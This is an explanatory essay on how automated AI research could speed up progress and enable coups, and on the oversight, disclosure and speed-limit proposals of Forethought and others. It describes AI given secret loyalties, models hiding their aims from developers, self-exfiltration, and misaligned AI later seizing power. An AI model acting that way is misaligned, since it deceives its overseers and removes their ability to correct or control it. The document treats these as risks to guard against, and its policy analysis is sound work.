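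In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) adds the limit on parallel research that Ho and Whitfill found missing from standard growth models. He assumes that useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags badly, automation may raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, and he expects AI agents to be much easier to coordinate than people. Even without endless acceleration, a steady tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. But researchers have barely begun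 to study how large a speed-up is possible.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that better AI does little to speed up deployment. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, since an AI can't remove these outside obstacles by redesigning itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress in its reply, *AI As Profoundly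 Abnormal Technology*.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that everyday life would see a century's worth of change in ten years, but slow governments are part of what worries MacAskill and Moorhouse. An AI developer can start using a new model as soon as it finishes training, while a ministry may take years to approve it. If adoption is this uneven, faster AI progress widens the gap between developers and the institutions meant to oversee them.

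### Who would control an intelligence explosion

The size of that gap depends partly on how much the leading developer needs from others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three cases by how much of the work behind AI progress is automated.

| Type | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would control it |
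|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI software only | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the US |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to produce the new chips | About 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build chip factories | About 90% | Also mining, construction and energy companies, with larger roles for China and the Gulf states |

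The percentages are very rough. They assume that AI has fully automated the work in question, and they ignore regulation and conflict.

A software explosion needs no new chips, so chip suppliers and the countries where they operate would lose the influence they would have over a slower explosion.

Faster progress also makes a small lead matter more. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software improves at about eight times its earlier pace, so a company three months ahead of its rival would be ahead by about two years of software progress at the old rate. In Eth and Davidson's simple model with r at 3, the explosion takes less than three months, so a company with a three-month lead would finish before its rival started. These comparisons assume that the rival can't copy or steal the leader's methods. The lead would also shrink once the leader began to run out of software improvements.

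A slower, more widely shared explosion would not necessarily favour democracies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think authoritarian countries might do well in a full-stack explosion, because they can expand industry quickly and may be able to save and reinvest more of their income.

### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

A company or government with a large lead in AI would still need people to turn that lead into political control, at least for now. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what happens if AI removes that dependence. The scenario involves AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. A leader with such systems could do without most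 human supporters. The report identifies three risk factors, and automated AI research makes each one worse.

AI systems might be openly loyal to the leader of an institution. A president could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and a chief executive could insist that AI systems working as engineers follow management's instructions. Either could do this without yet planning a coup. Better rules are also hard to write because nobody has settled what an AI should do when laws and orders conflict or when authorities disagree about what is legal. Once AI does the research at an AI company, fewer employees can refuse or report an improper order. Millions of AI systems doing research could also advance military technology so fast that armed forces rush to deploy autonomous systems before settling whom those systems should obey.

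Someone might build a secret loyalty into an AI system, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, if open loyalty would cause an outcry. In 2025 this would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI research were automated, an executive could give the task to AI systems, and few humans would be left to check their work. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later models, including ones that governments buy. If the company was far ahead of everyone else, outside auditors might not be able to detect the loyalty.

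A small group could also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rivals with similar systems could use them to resist a power grab, but developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once progress accelerated, those months would mean a much bigger gap in capability. Access could narrow inside the company too. Many researchers now need the newest models to do their jobs. If AI did that work, executives or officials could keep the models to themselves on security grounds, perhaps sincerely. They could then use the models' advice to get systems loyal to them adopted elsewhere.

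### Evidence and conjecture

History suggests that coups need cooperation, but mostly passive cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side, so a minority can succeed by convincing the rest that it has already won. The new rulers then need society to go along with them. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave up power because dissatisfaction was so widespread. On this account, AI might help most after a coup, when the rulers could use it to replace people who stopped cooperating.

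The evidence is strongest for coups by heads of state. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but elected leaders have dismantled the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela. A president who wanted loyal AI could ask for it publicly and offer a legal justification. Davidson calls a coup by an AI company more speculative. He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its products to seize power, and his closest precedent is a US fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country.

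Secret loyalties are also largely conjecture. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar called this deception basic and easy to discover in a 2025 assessment. In the interview, Davidson said that an executive might decide not to build in a secret loyalty for fear that a better test would expose it years later. Armed forces use many different systems, and he doubts that anyone can predict whether one company's AI could control enough of them. He is also unsure whether a head of state could seize power through exclusive access alone. Both kinds of loyalty become most dangerous once governments and armies deploy AI widely, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give institutions more time to respond.

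### The risk that the AI is misaligned

Anyone who staged such a coup would have to trust the AI, and Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that this might discourage people. An executive who had built a secret loyalty into a model would know that models can hide their goals, and should wonder whether this one had hidden goals of its own. Even a 5% chance of starting an AI takeover might deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

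Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI can hide its own goals from its developers. A company could put huge research effort into helping a model pass outsiders' tests, while a misaligned model would have to work out by itself how to pass the company's tests. He also notes that many people already expect companies to deploy AI widely despite some risk of misalignment. But he concedes that a company planning a coup would need to spread its AI through the military faster than its competitors, and that fear of misalignment would discourage this.

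The objection therefore applies only to people who distrust their AI. Someone who wrongly trusted theirs could still attempt a coup, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that the AI might later take power for itself. In that case, misalignment would make the outcome worse without preventing the coup. Progress on alignment would not remove the danger either, because a coup leader needs AI that reliably follows instructions.

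## What Forethought asks governments to do

Existing laws on frontier AI have the weakness Eth and Davidson warned about. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If training became 100 times as efficient, a developer could use 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one at that threshold, and the law would not cover that model.

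The largest companies would probably stay above the threshold, because they would use better software to train stronger models on all their chips. But regulators could infer less and less from the threshold about what those models could do. If a company kept its best model for its own research, regulators might not know it existed. Eth and Davidson conclude that regulators would have to follow companies' research progress and evaluate their most capable internal models, both of which require access to the companies.

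### Measuring the pace of progress, and limiting it

Eth and Davidson call their policy ideas preliminary, and they leave open whether companies should adopt them voluntarily or governments should require them.

Forethought wants developers to keep measuring their own software progress and to disclose the results to trusted third parties. Before training a new model, and before deploying it, a developer would also assess how much AI research the model could do by itself. Tests should give the model the best available tools so that they don't underestimate its abilities. Developers could also measure how much current models raise their employees' productivity and extrapolate to stronger models.

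The most demanding proposal is a speed limit. Companies would commit not to build systems that push software progress across the whole field past a set pace, for example five times the recent one, unless they had certain protections in place:

- Security strong enough to stop both well-resourced states and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company.
- Alignment techniques, confinement and internal monitoring that would prevent a misaligned model from corrupting its successors.
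- Outside oversight that the public can follow, with third parties signing off on high-stakes decisions.

By late 2026 this limit looked much closer, but also harder to apply. METR's central estimate implies that Anthropic's software was improving about three times as fast as before. But that estimate is very uncertain, and the limit is meant for the whole field, where progress had sped up less. Someone would also have to define "recent". If regulators updated the baseline every year, progress could double in speed every year without breaching a fivefold limit. And if full automation brings an eightfold jump, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, one new model could take a company from well below the limit to well above it, so assessing models before they are trained matters more than monitoring the pace of progress.

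In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose the simpler step of agreeing on a trigger point in advance, such as AI doing 50% of machine learning researchers' work. They worry that if each advance is modest, people will never agree that anything serious has begun. Anthropic's 26% figure shows how much the trigger's definition would matter, because nobody has settled how much human supervision a task can involve and still count as automated.

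### What developers would disclose

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups asks for more than research metrics, because a model's capabilities reveal little about who is using it.

| Information | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities in AI research, weapons development, hacking, strategy and persuasion, including those of models used only internally | Act before anyone misuses them |
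| Who uses AI, for what, and with how much compute | Notice illegitimate projects |
| Model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave) and evidence of how well models follow them | Object to rules that would let a model help with a coup |
| Safeguards against coups | Press developers with weak protections to improve them |
| The developer's own assessment of coup risk | Check its reasoning |

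Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ideally want all of this made public. Where that would endanger national security, enable misuse or expose trade secrets, they still want it shared with many of the developer's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

Auditors would need enough access to confirm that the disclosures are accurate and the redactions justified, so that officials without technical training can rely on them. To look for a secret loyalty, an auditor would also need the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its change history, and logs. Planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that are much easier to spot in the code than in the finished model's behaviour. If a company refuses this access, the report proposes that an internal team do the full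 audit while outsiders do a more limited one. Secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation would help whistleblowers expose what the audits miss. The report also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup.

Governments would use procurement, regulation and legislation to require technical protections as well. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and a designated team would try to plant a secret loyalty to see whether anyone caught it. These protections have to work against senior executives, who might otherwise demand an exemption.

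Governments also need to be able to interpret the information they receive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that governments should pay experts more and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. In 2025 they noted that US and UK civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. They recommend relaxing those restrictions, negotiating confidentiality agreements with developers, and training staff before they urgently need AI advice.

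### Limits on the government's own AI

A president could openly make AI loyal to himself rather than doing so in secret, so the coups report also proposes limits on governments. Government AI should follow the law and serve no party or individual. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments could either have each human officer command only a small group of autonomous weapons, or require several people to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, they could prohibit autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens.

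Buying from several manufacturers would not be enough if they all used the same company's AI to design and pilot their weapons, because that company could compromise every system. Forethought therefore recommends involving several AI developers and including a hard-coded off-switch that doesn't depend on a model behaving as intended.

Under Forethought's proposal, access to powerful AI would depend on what the AI can do. Strategic advice should normally be available to everyone. Hacking abilities should go first to the people securing critical systems, and AI research abilities to employees and auditors. Few people should have access to military abilities, but several government bodies should oversee their development.

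Even the rule that AI should follow the law has drawbacks. In the AXRP interview, Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal, and asked whether law-abiding AI would prevent illegal breakaways that turn out well. Davidson accepted that such AI might lock in too much. Once the United States automates its army, he said, it has implicitly decided whom the army will support if California tries to secede. Training AI to defer to a committee's reading of the law would let the committee stage a coup. The report's most confident advice is to spend heavily on finding such cases and testing models on them before deployment.

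### One project or several

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend against merging US frontier AI development into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary. Merging, which some people support, could reduce racing between companies, free up resources for safety, and make models harder to steal. But nobody outside the project would know enough to audit it for secret loyalties, and it would have no competitors pushing it to share its best models. The government and the armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect everything they used.

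If a government centralises AI development anyway, Forethought would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation, with several organisations selling access to the models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the partnership, and no official could make major decisions alone.

Davidson was less categorical in the interview. He thinks current checks on companies and the executive are so weak that a carefully designed central project could lower the risk of a coup. But he thinks several regulated projects would lower it further, and that two could provide much of the benefit. Each company's AI could audit the other's, or one AI could control a military robot while the other could shut it down. This works only if the two systems are independent. If both companies trained on the same compromised data, for example, their AIs might share a hidden loyalty.

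### When oversight strengthens a head of state

Whoever controls a regulator that can stop a company could also use that power for their own ends. A president could learn from the disclosures which developer had the best model for political strategy, demand a version without safeguards, and threaten to block the developer's next release if it refused. For this reason, the coups report recommends giving information to legislators of all parties and writing contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous projects.

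Forethought accepts that a determined leader might remove many of these protections, but it gives several reasons for hope. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Many potential coup leaders are probably opportunists who would never try if the chance didn't arise. As long as nobody knows who will end up with the advantage, everyone has a reason to agree on limits.

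Davidson said in the interview that companies might be in a weak bargaining position if the executive demanded models without safeguards, which weakens the point about terms of service. Spreading authority among several bodies also depends on those bodies remaining independent. Leaders who dismantle democracy from within usually take over the courts and the legislature first, and if one party controls every branch, opposition legislators may know about a problem but be unable to stop it. The proposals therefore protect better against a secret plot inside a company than against a president who gathers power gradually and in public, although the historical evidence for the second danger is much stronger.

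### What the law required in late 2026

State governments are harder for a president to control, and California was the first state to regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill that Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 predates Forethought's papers.

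SB 53 does cover internal models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, though they may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Amendments weakened the bill before it passed. They made the assessments of internal models confidential instead of public, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to another analysis by the Legislature.

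New York's law is similar. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk highlights that developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

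These laws provide some of the visibility that Forethought wants, but developers assess themselves and write their own summaries. The summaries cover catastrophic risk, which both laws define by harms such as mass deaths and injuries. A company whose research had sped up fivefold would have to mention the speed-up only if its own assessment treated it as a source of such harm. The confidential summaries go to one executive office in each state, whereas Forethought wants legislators of several parties to receive them too.

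The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it also assess risks during development, but the Act's duties mostly concern models placed on the European market. It is less certain how the rules apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

In the US, Congress was considering stronger measures. A House draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, three bills called SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER combined the power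 to block unsafe models with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and left stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes SAFE AI and MONITOR as the strongest so far. It also reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

MONITOR would require developers to get a licence to release an advanced model. That alone would not stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one, which is where a software intelligence explosion would happen. All three bills would also put the new regulator in a department that answers to the president. On Forethought's reasoning, leaving state laws in force is valuable partly because it preserves a source of information outside the president's control.

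### Evaluators inside the companies

Voluntary arrangements went further than the law in some respects. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

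METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows why such access is useful. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. But after seeing examples that weren't public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government relying on published documents would have overrated the monitoring.

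Bank examiners, however, work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR has no such authority, and it can't decide alone what the public learns. The arrangements come close to the auditing that Forethought recommends, but they don't guarantee that any government sees the results.

### Uncertainty, leaks and foreign rivals

One objection to these proposals is that the dangers are speculative. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the US at about 10%, though he calls the figure very made up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which you can't buy once you smell smoke, and argue that much of it requires little sacrifice if the explosion never comes. This is a good defence of measurement, disclosure and hiring experts, but a weaker one of the speed limit, which could delay valuable research, or of security rules that slow down every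 researcher. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that burdensome protections would be easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, and they want research on less burdensome ones.

More disclosure also creates more opportunities for leaks. Telling legislators what a model can do reveals little about how to build it, but a foreign intelligence service would want the code and training data that auditors need. Auditors can reduce this risk by inspecting the material on the developer's premises without taking copies, though this makes them more dependent on the company.

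International competition is harder to deal with. If a leading developer keeps to the fivefold limit and is ahead by 15 months of progress at the old pace, a rival moving at eight times the old pace would catch up in five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that mandatory testing before deployment would probably need international agreement, because otherwise it could just help countries that ignored it. They suggest that a country with a large lead could slow down safely, and that others might accept its lead in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits. Making that promise credible would be hard, though AI might help. Eth and Davidson expect mutual assurance to make further agreements easier, but software progress is hard to observe from outside, so countries would need ways to verify it without trusting one another.

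MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that the explosion starts with less room for improvement and peaks at a slower pace. This would give society earlier access to AI advice, but less time for their other recommendations, which include international rules on who may claim resources in space, agreement to restrict missions beyond the Solar System, and research on which rights AI systems should have if they turn out to be conscious. They would also spread data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries to prevent any one of them from becoming dominant.

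### Whether to ban it instead

Others think governments should prevent an intelligence explosion, not just monitor one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would address the feedback loop more directly by banning self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, as Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

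Eth and Davidson lend this view some support when they warn that by the time clear signs of an explosion appear, it may be too late to introduce protections. If so, disclosure could accurately inform governments about an explosion they can no longer stop. Eth and Davidson propose the speed limit to address this problem, but it only works if someone enforces it.

A ban would face many of the same problems. Lawmakers would have to define self-improvement when AI already does a substantial share of AI research, and foreign developers might continue. A president seeking control would also have reason to capture a single department with authority over all advanced AI. And a ban on research inside a company depends on the government's ability to see what the company's models are doing, so its supporters need much of the same visibility that Forethought recommends. The Center for American Progress'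 *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both houses of Congress to address automated AI research. Such a committee could give legislators some of the expertise they would need for either approach.
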